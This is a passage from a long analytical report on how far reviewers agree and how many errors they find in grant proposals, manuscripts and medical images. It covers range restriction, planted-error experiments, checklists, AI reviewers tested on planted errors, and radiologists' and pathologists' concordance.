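To avoid this problem, a researcher has to set the quality of the proposals in advance. For *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) wrote summaries of invented proposals, including their strengths and weaknesses, and had 605 experienced reviewers score them from 1 (best) to 9. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and one with a risky scientific approach, a risky choice of investigator, or both. For the proposal with no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers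 chose the most common overall score. Among those who scored the proposal with both risks, only 29% did, and the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.93 to 1.35.

These reviewers didn't have to find the weaknesses, because the summary listed them. They evidently noticed them, since their average rating of the approach worsened from 2.3 for the flawless proposal to 4.7 for the one with both risks. But no more than 28% of reviewers gave the approach in the riskiest proposal the same rating, so they differed widely over how much the risk should count. They agreed more on the flawless proposal partly because its ratings were at the end of the scale. The riskiest proposal had a middling average of 4.0 overall, so the experiment provides little evidence about plainly bad proposals.

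### What predicts disagreement

For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The researchers published their predictions and analysis plan beforehand, and analysed 89,284 reviews after exclusions. For each review, they measured how far the score lay from the average that similar reviewers gave the same application. The average distance was 0.57 points.

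| Factor | Change in disagreement, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Specialist reviewers from outside the panel | +15% |
| Humanities, compared with mathematics and natural sciences | +13% |
| Ten years' passage of time | −12% |
| In-depth review | −6% |
| More varied budgets within a programme (one standard deviation) | −2% |
| Reviewers all of one gender, compared with an even mix | −2% |
| More varied reviewer ages (one standard deviation) | +1% |

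The size of the requested grant and the proportion of young reviewers made no detectable difference. Only four of the fifteen predictions held up. The researchers had expected specialists to agree more. They suggest that people with more expertise notice more issues on which informed reviewers can reasonably disagree.

Differences in reviewers' strictness also explain little of the disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3% of the variation in disagreement, and removing reviewers' strictness or leniency from the scores would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Differences between applications accounted for 24%, and 55% remained unexplained. Part of the 24% is built into the measure, because when an application has only two reviewers, both are equally far from their average. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from how particular reviewers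 interpret particular applications, so they expect more from clearer criteria and structured forms than from attempts to correct reviewers.

The study didn't test whether disagreement depends on an application's quality. Such a test would need care, because different measures of agreement can give opposite results. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam were closer to the average score than reviewers at the Kavli Trust, differing from it by an average of 0.54 points against 1.00. Yet the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer, which is higher when reviewers agree more, was lower at Dam (.18 against .26) because Dam's scores were bunched together.

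### When every proposal is good

The same effect makes the best-known experiment on grant review harder to interpret. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. Forty-three reviewers scored 25 real applications, with at least two scoring each one before they met in mock panels. The estimated intraclass correlation was zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to .14.

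The reviewers also wrote down each application's strengths and weaknesses, and these written evaluations showed no agreement either. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent in turning a number of weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed in how they did this. Two reviewers who each listed four weaknesses could therefore give quite different scores. Schmaling and Gallo's reviewers similarly read the same weaknesses and weighed them differently. Collecting lists of faults instead of scores would remove the disagreement over how to score them, but reviewers would still have to list the same faults.

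However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, some only after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that reliability falls towards zero when a sample contains only good proposals. This *range restriction* lowered the intraclass correlation for the batch of uniformly good essays. An example with eight proposals shows how large the effect can be. Suppose their true merits are 9, 10, 11 and so on up to 16 out of 20, and every reviewer's score is 3 points too high or 3 points too low, at random, so the errors have a variance of 9 for every proposal.

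| Proposals in the sample | Variance in true merit | Reliability of one score |
|---|---|---|
| All eight (9 to 16) | 5.25 | 5.25 / 14.25 = .37 |
| Best four (13 to 16) | 1.25 | 1.25 / 10.25 = .12 |
| Best two (15 and 16) | 0.25 | 0.25 / 9.25 = .03 |

The reviewers are equally accurate in every row. The two worst proposals would also give .03, so a researcher who compared the best two with all eight might wrongly conclude that reviewers have trouble only with strong proposals.

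Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 2,076 applications to the NIH and 72 to a smaller biomedical programme. The reliability of a single score was .34 and .37 in the complete sets. They then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated reliability for only the best ones. It stayed at or near zero in both sets until they included about the top 70% of applications. For the best 55 of the 72, the variance was .015 from real differences between proposals and .386 from noise, which gives a reliability of .04.

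Ranking the applications by the same scores being tested exaggerates the drop, because applications chosen for their similar average scores can't differ much in those averages, however much their true merits differ. Pier's study avoids this problem because earlier panels had chosen its applications, which came from roughly the top 18%. If merit follows a bell curve and the NIH had picked exactly the best 18%, range restriction would lower reliability from .34 to about .10. If the NIH had relied on the average of three ordinary reviews, it would have chosen some weaker applications too, and this more varied group would give a reliability of about .21. Range restriction can therefore explain much of Pier's result, though perhaps not all of it.

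When Erosheva and colleagues started from the bottom of the ranking, reliability began to rise once they included about 45% of the applications, compared with 70% when they started from the top. They conclude that reviewers were generally better at distinguishing among weak proposals than among strong ones. This is the best evidence from grant review that reviewers agree more on weak proposals. But the scoring scale may explain part of the result, since strong proposals that cluster near the best possible score have little room to differ. Weak proposals may also vary more in quality.

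### What happens if a different panel meets

*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) estimated how much the choice of panel members affects which proposals are funded. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded 620 of 2,705 proposals in 2009. The researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the panel members' scores and recorded which proposals would have been funded each time.

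| Outcome across the simulated panels | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Only 41% of the funded proposals were certain to be funded, whereas 80% of the rejected ones were certain to be rejected. This gap could arise even if reviewers judged weak proposals no better than strong ones, because the council funded only 23% of applicants, which put its cut-off well above the average proposal. On a bell curve, the proposals with uncertain outcomes range from about 0.45 standard deviations below the cut-off to 0.6 above it, which is nearly symmetrical. Far more proposals lie below that range than above it. If the council had funded half of its applicants, a range of half a standard deviation on each side would have left 31% of proposals certain to be funded and 31% certain to be rejected.

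The simulation may understate the role of chance, because it could only reshuffle the scores of people who had sat on the same panel. In the mock NIH panels, reviewers' scores converged during discussion. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of .08 among individual reviewers before the meetings and .67 within panels afterwards. Between panels it was −.05 after discussion, so each panel had reached its own consensus, which the other panels didn't share.

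### Screening proposals and drawing lots

Reviewers can be useful for screening out weak proposals even if they judge weak proposals no better than strong ones, because screening is easier than picking winners. Suppose a funder averages three reviews per proposal, with the reliability of .61 that Erosheva and colleagues found for the full range of NIH applications, and errors are equally large at every level of merit. If the funder rejects the lower-scoring half, it loses only about 2% of the proposals that truly belong in the best tenth, because few errors are large enough to move an excellent proposal below the middle. If it selects only the top-scoring tenth, it misses about 45% of those proposals. It would do just as badly at identifying exactly the worst tenth.

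The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and colleagues used their experiment to recommend that funders eliminate the weaker proposals and choose among the rest at random. Such a lottery doesn't require fine distinctions that reviewers may be unable to make, and it prevents personal preferences from deciding between good proposals.

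Supporters can also cite *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, in which Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) found that NIH grants' scores were poor predictors of how productive the research later was. But they could study only funded grants, so range restriction weakens this evidence too.

If scores contain some information about which proposals are good, a lottery also funds fewer of the best ones. Under the same assumptions as before, a funder with money for a tenth of its applicants would support about 55% of the truly best tenth by following the scores. Drawing lots among the top-scoring fifth would support about 39% of them, and drawing lots among the top-scoring half only about 20%. Erosheva and colleagues instead suggest a second stage in which reviewers compare only the strong proposals. Reviewers might order these better in a separate stage,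 because those who have to score everything from hopeless to excellent may concentrate on separating out the weak proposals.

Several funders already use lotteries to choose among proposals. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done so since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, drawing from proposals that reviewers consider viable and potentially transformative. The British Academy began using a lottery in 2022 for small research grants, drawing from proposals that pass a quality check. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels can't separate proposals near the funding line.

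## Do referees find the same flaws in the same manuscript?

Two referees who both recommend rejection may have noticed quite different problems. Comparing their written criticisms, rather than their recommendations, would show whether they did, but it wouldn't show how many flaws they both missed, because nobody knows how many an ordinary manuscript contains. Some researchers have therefore planted errors in manuscripts and measured the share that referees found.

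### Planted errors

The largest of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers up to three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. They were more likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study.

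Before the second paper, some reviewers attended a day of training and others worked through a training package on their own. These groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in that paper, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. The advantage had disappeared when they reviewed the third paper six months later.

Reviewers also differed in how thorough they were. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good and their results had differed only by chance, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

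Two earlier experiments had similar results. Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted eight weaknesses in another *BMJ* manuscript, and the 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. Baxt and colleagues (1998) put ten major errors into a manuscript about an invented trial of a migraine treatment and had about 200 reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal read it. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

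### What several reviewers find together

Journals use more than one referee partly so that one will catch what another misses. If each reviewer finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* reviewers together find this share of the flaws:

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Two reviewers both find a flaw with probability *p*², and at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The share of flaws found by both, out of those found by either, is therefore:

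overlap = *p*² / (1 − (1 − *p*)²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

With the *BMJ* reviewers' *p* of .29, three reviewers together find 1 − .71³, or about 64%, of the flaws. Two reviewers share .29 / 1.71, or about 17%, of the flaws that either found. (The overlap measure used for the two teachers' marked passages would give 29%, because it counts each shared flaw twice, once for each list.) If a paper has nine flaws, two such reviewers will find none in common 45% of the time.

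This helps explain a well-known result from psychology journals. Fiske and Fogg (1990) compared the criticisms in 402 reviews of 153 papers and found that two reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common, though they rarely contradicted each other. Reviewers who each notice only a small share of a paper's flaws would produce much the same pattern even if they agreed entirely about what counts as a flaw. Editors may also have intended some of the low overlap, if they chose referees for their different expertise.

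*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found a little more overlap in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, 26% of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review, close to the overlap expected from a recall of .29. Reviewers commented on the same part of the paper in 44% of cases, but often objected to different things about it.

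The formulas wrongly assume that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose two thirds of reviewers spot each of a manuscript's three obvious flaws, but only a tenth spot each of its six obscure ones. The average reviewer still finds 29% of the flaws, but the other figures change.

| | Nine equally visible flaws | Three conspicuous and six obscure flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found by one reviewer | 29% | 29% |
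| Found by three reviewers | 64% | 50% |
| Found by seven reviewers | 91% | 68% |
| Overlap between two reviewers | 17% | 37% |

Reviewers in the second case agree more but find fewer flaws in total, because they find the same conspicuous ones. High overlap therefore doesn't mean that few flaws remain. If the editor picks reviewers at random, differences in thoroughness between them don't reduce coverage in this way, because a careful reviewer is as likely as a careless one to join the panel.

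An editor also can't conclude much when reviewers don't mention a flaw. If there is a 50% chance that a manuscript has a particular flaw, and three reviewers who each have a recall of .29 don't mention it, the chance falls only to about 26%. If only a tenth of reviewers would spot the flaw, the chance falls to 42%.

### Short lists and correct verdicts

All this assumes that referees try to list everything wrong with a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, was an unwitting subject in one of the *BMJ*'s experiments, apparently Godlee's. She described it in a letter to *Times Higher Education* responding to an attack on peer review by Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal. She had told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. The experimenters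 would have counted this as finding at most three errors out of eight, even though one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper.

The shortest lists came from reviewers who didn't recommend rejection, so early stopping is probably not the main reason for short lists. Baxt's reviewers found 39% of the major errors if they recommended rejection, 30% if they recommended revision and 17% if they recommended acceptance. In the larger *BMJ* experiment, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Some of those who recommended rejection may well have stopped early and could have listed more errors if asked, but reviewers who recommended acceptance had no fatal flaw to stop at and still found the fewest errors.

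Greenhalgh's point about verdicts is stronger. Untrained reviewers found only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second *BMJ* paper, but 76% of them recommended rejection, so most reached a reasonable verdict from an incomplete list. It's hard to say how much credit they deserve, because no comparison group read the same paper without the errors, and reviewers who reject most papers would have rejected this one too. In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were half as high, so something other than the number of weaknesses must have influenced the verdicts.

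Whether a paper's results are positive can also affect how many errors referees find. Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent an invented clinical trial to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 of them reviewed it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that the trial's two versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Each version contained five planted errors, which Science News' *Journal bias* describes as subtle. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the identical methods section higher in the positive version, much as Mahoney's referees had in the 1970s.

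Early stopping can't explain these low figures, since 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 80% recommended publishing the no-difference version. By the coverage formula, three reviewers would find 43% of the errors in the no-difference version but only 23% in the positive one. Adding reviewers doesn't remove this difference, because they would all be less critical of the positive version.

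### Do experts agree that a flaw is real?

A reviewer who doesn't mention a flaw may still agree that it is one. Kim and colleagues could separate omission from disagreement because they had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms by human and AI reviewers. This is fault confirmation, since the reviewers had already done the searching. Two experts independently judged 908 of the criticisms.

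| Question about the criticism | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct and clearly stated? (yes or no) | 86% | .28 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 60% | .31 |
| Does it come with enough evidence? (yes or no) | 88% | .12 |

The experts agreed much more often on whether a criticism was correct than on how significant it was, but the size of this gap depends on how we correct for chance. They considered nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, so they would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 for such lopsided data, and on that measure agreement is much higher for correctness (.82) than for significance (.44).

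Which coefficient is more useful depends on what the judgements are for. Filtering out mistaken criticisms requires experts to agree on which ones are mistaken, and here they often didn't. If the two experts rejected criticisms equally often, the published figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. So besides the difficulty of noticing flaws, experts disagree about doubtful ones even after someone has pointed them out. However, experts rated significance only for criticisms they had accepted as correct, so the kappas for correctness and significance don't come from quite the same set of criticisms.

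### Checklists

Reviewers might miss less if they knew what to look for. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each checked one manuscript using COBPeer, an online tool that has yes-or-no questions covering nine areas, such as whether the manuscript explains how patients were randomised and whether its main outcome matches the one registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with the reviews that the journals had originally received, judging both against the consensus of two experienced systematic reviewers.

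| | Early-career researchers with checklist | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate areas identified | 352 of 421 (84%) | 80 of 421 (19%) |
| Adequate areas wrongly flagged | 241 of 650 (37%) | 131 of 650 (20%) |
| Areas classified correctly per manuscript | 6.39 of 9 | 5.03 of 9 |
| Kappa with the standard | .43 | −.01 |

The journals' reviewers objected to adequate reporting as often as to inadequate reporting, so their objections didn't help identify which areas were inadequate. This was true even though manuscripts had 2.5 reviewers on average and an objection from any one of them counted. But the comparison with the early-career researchers is uneven, because they had special training and only one task. The journals' reviewers had the rest of the paper to assess, and nobody had asked them to check the nine areas.

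The checklist also produced many false alarms. It classed an area as inadequate if a single detail was missing, while the systematic reviewers objected only to omissions that would hinder their own work. For the reporting of harms to patients, the early-career researchers flagged 97% of the inadequate manuscripts but also 92% of the adequate ones, so their answers barely distinguished the two. For trial registration, they flagged 89% of the inadequate manuscripts and 5% of the adequate ones. Registration is easy to check because the manuscript either gives the details or doesn't.

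Less demanding uses of checklists have been disappointing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled randomised trials and found that checklists did not improve the final manuscripts, although adding a statistical reviewer did. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that emails reminding reviewers to check reporting guidelines probably make little or no difference. Reviewers can ignore such reminders, whereas COBPeer required an answer to every question.

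### AI systems that look for errors

AI systems can look for errors far more cheaply than people can, and researchers now test them in the same way. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems or configurations. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93. Litvak ran the tests in March and June 2026, so newer models may do better. The best system caught more than twice the share of errors that the *BMJ* reviewers caught, and the worst caught about the same share, but the papers and errors differed, so these figures don't establish how AI systems compare with people.

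Litvak's results also show that systems tend to miss the same errors when some are harder to spot than others. If the systems had missed errors independently at these rates, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Instead, they all missed the same seven, each a place where Litvak had deleted information. In one paper, the deleted text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Other tests concentrate on different kinds of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, includes contradictions that a reader can catch by comparing two passages, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results.

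A critic that comments indiscriminately can still have high recall. The system with the highest score in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were justified. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by also giving each system a copy of every paper without the planted errors, to count false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both recall and precision for an AI checker of published AI papers. The checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and when it searched 60 unaltered papers, people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged, or 83%.

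People and the checker also largely agreed on which of the confirmed mistakes were substantive. The checker called 76 of them substantive and the people 86, with 62 in common, for a kappa of about .66. Kim's experts reached a kappa of only .31 on the significance of criticisms, perhaps because their criticisms included matters of interpretation as well as clear mistakes.

Using several AI reviewers adds less than the coverage formula suggests. In Kim's study, a single AI reviewer made 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as a second human did. Three independent AI reviewers would cover 61%, but the three in the study covered only 46% because they tended to repeat each other. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people.

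In mathematics, a computer can check every logical step of a proof if someone first translates the proof into a formal language. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company did this for the classification of finite simple groups, which identifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff produced the formal version in 24 days.

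The work exposed errors that referees and later readers had missed, most of them minor. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists it as the source of counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The classification as a whole also holds, so the referees missed real faults in the papers behind it but did not let through a false main result.

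## Do radiologists agree more on whether something is wrong than on how to grade it?

Radiologists look for faults, much like referees, but researchers can study each stage of their judgement separately. A radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) has to notice any abnormality, classify it (as a lump or a cluster of calcium specks, for example), grade how suspicious it looks and recommend what to do next. If people agree more readily on faults than on degrees of quality, two radiologists should agree more on whether there is an abnormality than on how suspicious it looks. Researchers can also check radiologists' accuracy against biopsies and later scans, a check that isn't available for ordinary manuscripts.

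### Finding a nodule and confirming it

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest scan that may be an early cancer. A group of American research hospitals had radiologists mark nodules on CT scans to help engineers develop detection software. Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, analysed the first 30 scans. In the first reading, which is fault finding, four experienced chest radiologists each read every scan alone and marked every nodule at least 3 mm across. In the second, which is close to fault confirmation, each radiologist saw the other three's marks, without names, and decided again.

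| Radiologists who marked the spot as a nodule of 3 mm or more | Working alone | After seeing colleagues' marks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17 |
| Two | 15 | 12 |
| Three | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 24 | 27 |
| Total | 71 | 59 |

When the four radiologists worked alone, only 34% of the nodules marked by any of them were marked by all four. Unanimity among four people is a demanding standard, though. Between two radiologists, the average overlap (twice the number of shared marks divided by the two radiologists' total marks) was .68, far above the .29 expected for two *BMJ* referees looking for planted errors.

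After the radiologists saw each other's marks, the overlap rose to .77, little more than a quarter of the way from its earlier value to 1. If oversights had caused all the disagreement, the overlap should have risen almost to 1, because few people overlook a spot that a colleague has already marked. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a spot that everyone could see counted as a nodule of that size.

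The radiologists agreed almost completely about some nodules and hardly at all about others. Of the 71 nodules, 24 had four marks and 29 had only one. If all 71 had been equally easy to recognise, the same total number of marks would have left about 7 nodules with four marks and 14 with only one.

Seeing a colleague's opinion can also change a judgement without making it more accurate. The radiologists marked smaller nodules and other abnormalities too. At 29 of all the marked spots, the only radiologist who had made a mark deleted it after seeing that nobody else had made one, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing the original one.

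In the completed database, radiologists still disagreed after they had all looked at the same spots. *The LIDC/IDRI thoracic CT database of lung nodules* (Armato et al., 2011) describes 1,018 scans with the marks that four radiologists settled on after seeing each other's. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 nodules of 3 mm or more. All four marked 928 of these (35%), while 777 (29%) were marked by only one. The researchers had deliberately left "nodule" undefined because they doubted that a verbal definition could capture it.

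Some of this disagreement was about size. If a mark for a smaller nodule also counts as agreement, the share with four marks rises from 35% to 58%. So asking whether something is there can also involve a judgement of degree, and radiologists who differ only on the degree will appear to disagree about whether anything is there.

### Grading mammograms and deciding on biopsies

Elmore and colleagues (1994) gave ten radiologists the same 150 mammograms, including 27 from women with confirmed breast cancer. The radiologists graded each mammogram as normal, probably benign, indeterminate or suspicious for cancer. They also recommended what to do next, which gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether to take a biopsy. *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994) describes the experiment in more detail.

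Radiologists' biopsy decisions were barely more reliable than their grades. Pairs of radiologists typically agreed on 85% of biopsy decisions and 78% of grades, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .49 for biopsies and .47 for grades. The comparison is slightly uneven because the figures for grades give partial credit for near misses. Kappa for biopsies ranged from .20 to .69 across pairs.

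The radiologists had very different thresholds for action. One recommended a biopsy for 9% of the women and another for 31%. Individual radiologists wanted immediate further tests for anywhere from 11% to 65% of the women without cancer. Radiologists who found more of the cancers often raised more false alarms too, so some of them disagreed more about how much suspicion should lead to action than about what they saw.

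Radiologists also disagreed about where the problem was. For 42% of the women, at least two radiologists put the most significant abnormality in different breasts, but they disagreed about which breast to biopsy for only 9%. The second figure would be lower anyway, because fewer radiologists recommended biopsies, which left fewer chances to disagree. But it suggests that when two radiologists recommended a biopsy, they were usually concerned about the same breast, unlike two referees who reject a paper for unrelated reasons.

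Howard and her colleagues later brought most of the radiologists together to discuss six disputed cases. One case involved a woman who turned out not to have cancer. Three radiologists had called her mammogram normal, one probably benign, four indeterminate and two suspicious. One radiologist said the area around the nipple looked different in the two breasts and had seemed malignant. Another had called the mammogram normal and was shocked to have missed this difference. A third considered the difference within the normal range. A fourth had concentrated on some calcium specks instead, and a fifth was worried about the specks because a few looked irregular. The grades therefore reflected an oversight, different thresholds and attention to different findings, which a kappa for the grades can't separate.

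### Are the worst cases the easiest to agree on?

The NeurIPS data couldn't show whether people judge the worst items more reliably than the best, because none of the cut-offs isolated the worst papers. Medical grades make this test possible. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022) compares twelve radiologists' ratings of 628 breasts with an expert's. The ratings use BI-RADS, a standard scale from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer).

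Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) ran a similar comparison for tissue samples in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. They had 115 pathologists each examine 60 samples under a microscope, and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. The four possible diagnoses were benign; atypia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts; and invasive cancer, which has spread beyond the ducts.

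Each scale can be split in two at several points. The published counts give the following kappas between individual readers and the reference judgement.

| Cases counted as positive | Share of cases, according to the reference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms** | | |
| Benign finding or worse | 71% | .32 |
| Probably benign or worse | 26% | .40 |
| Suspicious or worse | 18% | .56 |
| Highly suggestive of cancer | 9% | .63 |
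| **Tissue samples** | | |
| Atypia or worse | 70% | .64 |
| DCIS or worse | 40% | .79 |
| Invasive cancer | 10% | .91 |

Kappa rises steadily with severity in both studies. Base rates can't easily explain this, because kappa usually falls when a cut-off isolates a small group at one end of a scale, as it did for the best NeurIPS papers. Here the smallest and most serious group has the highest kappa. Of the comparisons so far, this one most strongly supports the claim that people agree best on serious failures.

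However, the cause may be that the worst cases in these studies were also the clearest. The pathologists matched the reference for 87% of benign samples, 48% of atypia, 84% of DCIS and 96% of invasive cancers. They did well on benign samples too, and had the most trouble with atypia, which they called benign 35% of the time. Elmore and colleagues point out that tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and pathologists have to impose boundaries on it. Before discussing the samples, even the three specialists matched their eventual consensus on only 80% of atypia, compared with 97% of invasive cancers.

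The choice of samples made the distinction between benign tissue and atypia look especially unreliable. Atypia accounts for 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice but made up 30% of this set, so unusually many samples were close to the boundary. By contrast, only one of the 23 invasive cancers was mostly DCIS with a tiny invasive area, and two of the three specialists initially missed it. Agreement on invasive cancer would probably have been lower if the set had contained more cancers like it.

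The same judgement can look more or less reliable depending on which cases a study includes. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (2023) summarises a review of 27 studies of how consistently pathologists diagnose breast samples. In studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, pathologists misclassified between 0% and 3.2% of benign samples as DCIS. In studies of samples that doctors had sent for a second opinion, which tend to be harder to diagnose, they misclassified up to 34%.

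Mammograms also suggest that radiologists' agreement depends on how clear a problem is, rather than how serious it is. An expert puts a breast in the top BI-RADS category because it looks like cancer, so that category leaves out cancers that are hard to see. Howard's 27 cancer patients included such cases, since doctors diagnosed some of the cancers more than a year after the mammogram. One radiologist called 23 of the 27 mammograms suspicious, while another called only 10 suspicious and 6 normal. Radiologists agreed much less on cancers that weren't obvious, even though those cancers are just as serious.

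Pathologists also agree only moderately on how severe a known abnormality is. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists from the Netherlands, the UK and the US graded DCIS from 425 women as low, intermediate or high. Their kappa was .50, well below the .79 for distinguishing DCIS or worse from milder conditions. Part of the gap may be range restriction, because all 425 women had DCIS, so their samples varied less. The two kappas also came from different pathologists and were calculated differently. Shared instructions may help a little, since kappa was .58 among pathologists who used the UK guidelines.

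### Rare faults are easier to miss

The proportion of cases that contain a fault can affect both how often people miss faults and how researchers should interpret agreement. People miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. This matters in breast screening because, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer.

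To measure the effect in a working clinic, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 old cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half were from women with confirmed cancer and half from healthy women. They added the cases slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the total. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each added case was read by just one of them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, with cancers making up half the cases.

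| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

Most of the cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible to other radiologists. In the test session, all six radiologists found 7 of these 15 visible cancers, and at least one found each of the other 8.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the test session was an experiment and that their answers wouldn't affect any patient. They think this should, if anything, have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic. Laboratory experiments can change prevalence while keeping the setting the same. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes one in which volunteers looked for a target among other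 objects. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. This is often sensible, since a doubtful sign is more likely to be a false alarm when true cases are rare. But a higher threshold may not fully explain the clinic's results. A standard model of such decisions assumes that the visible evidence varies as much among cancers as among healthy cases. Under that model, a threshold high enough to raise missed cancers from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%. They fell only to 20%, though an estimate from 50 healthy cases is imprecise. The radiologists may also have stopped searching sooner, as people do in laboratory experiments when targets are rare.

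The prevalence effect also makes it harder to measure recall with planted errors. The *BMJ*'s test papers each contained nine major errors, far more than a good manuscript should contain. If referees respond to rarity as radiologists do, they may find an even smaller share of the errors in papers that contain only one or two.

### What a second reader adds

Some screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every scan. The lung scans show how much extra readers can find. From the numbers of marks in the first reading, one can calculate how many of the 71 nodules an average group of each size would have marked:

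| Radiologists reading each scan | Nodules that at least one of them marked |
|---|---|
| One | 41 |
| Two | 54 |
| Three | 64 |
| Four | 71 |

A second reader increases the number of nodules found by 13, or nearly a third, and even the fourth adds 7. But the later additions are increasingly doubtful. None of the other three readers had marked any of the fourth reader's 7 as nodules. After the radiologists saw each other's marks, none of them still marked 12 of the 71 as nodules of 3 mm or more. Extra readers therefore find more real faults but also create more work for whoever has to confirm the findings.

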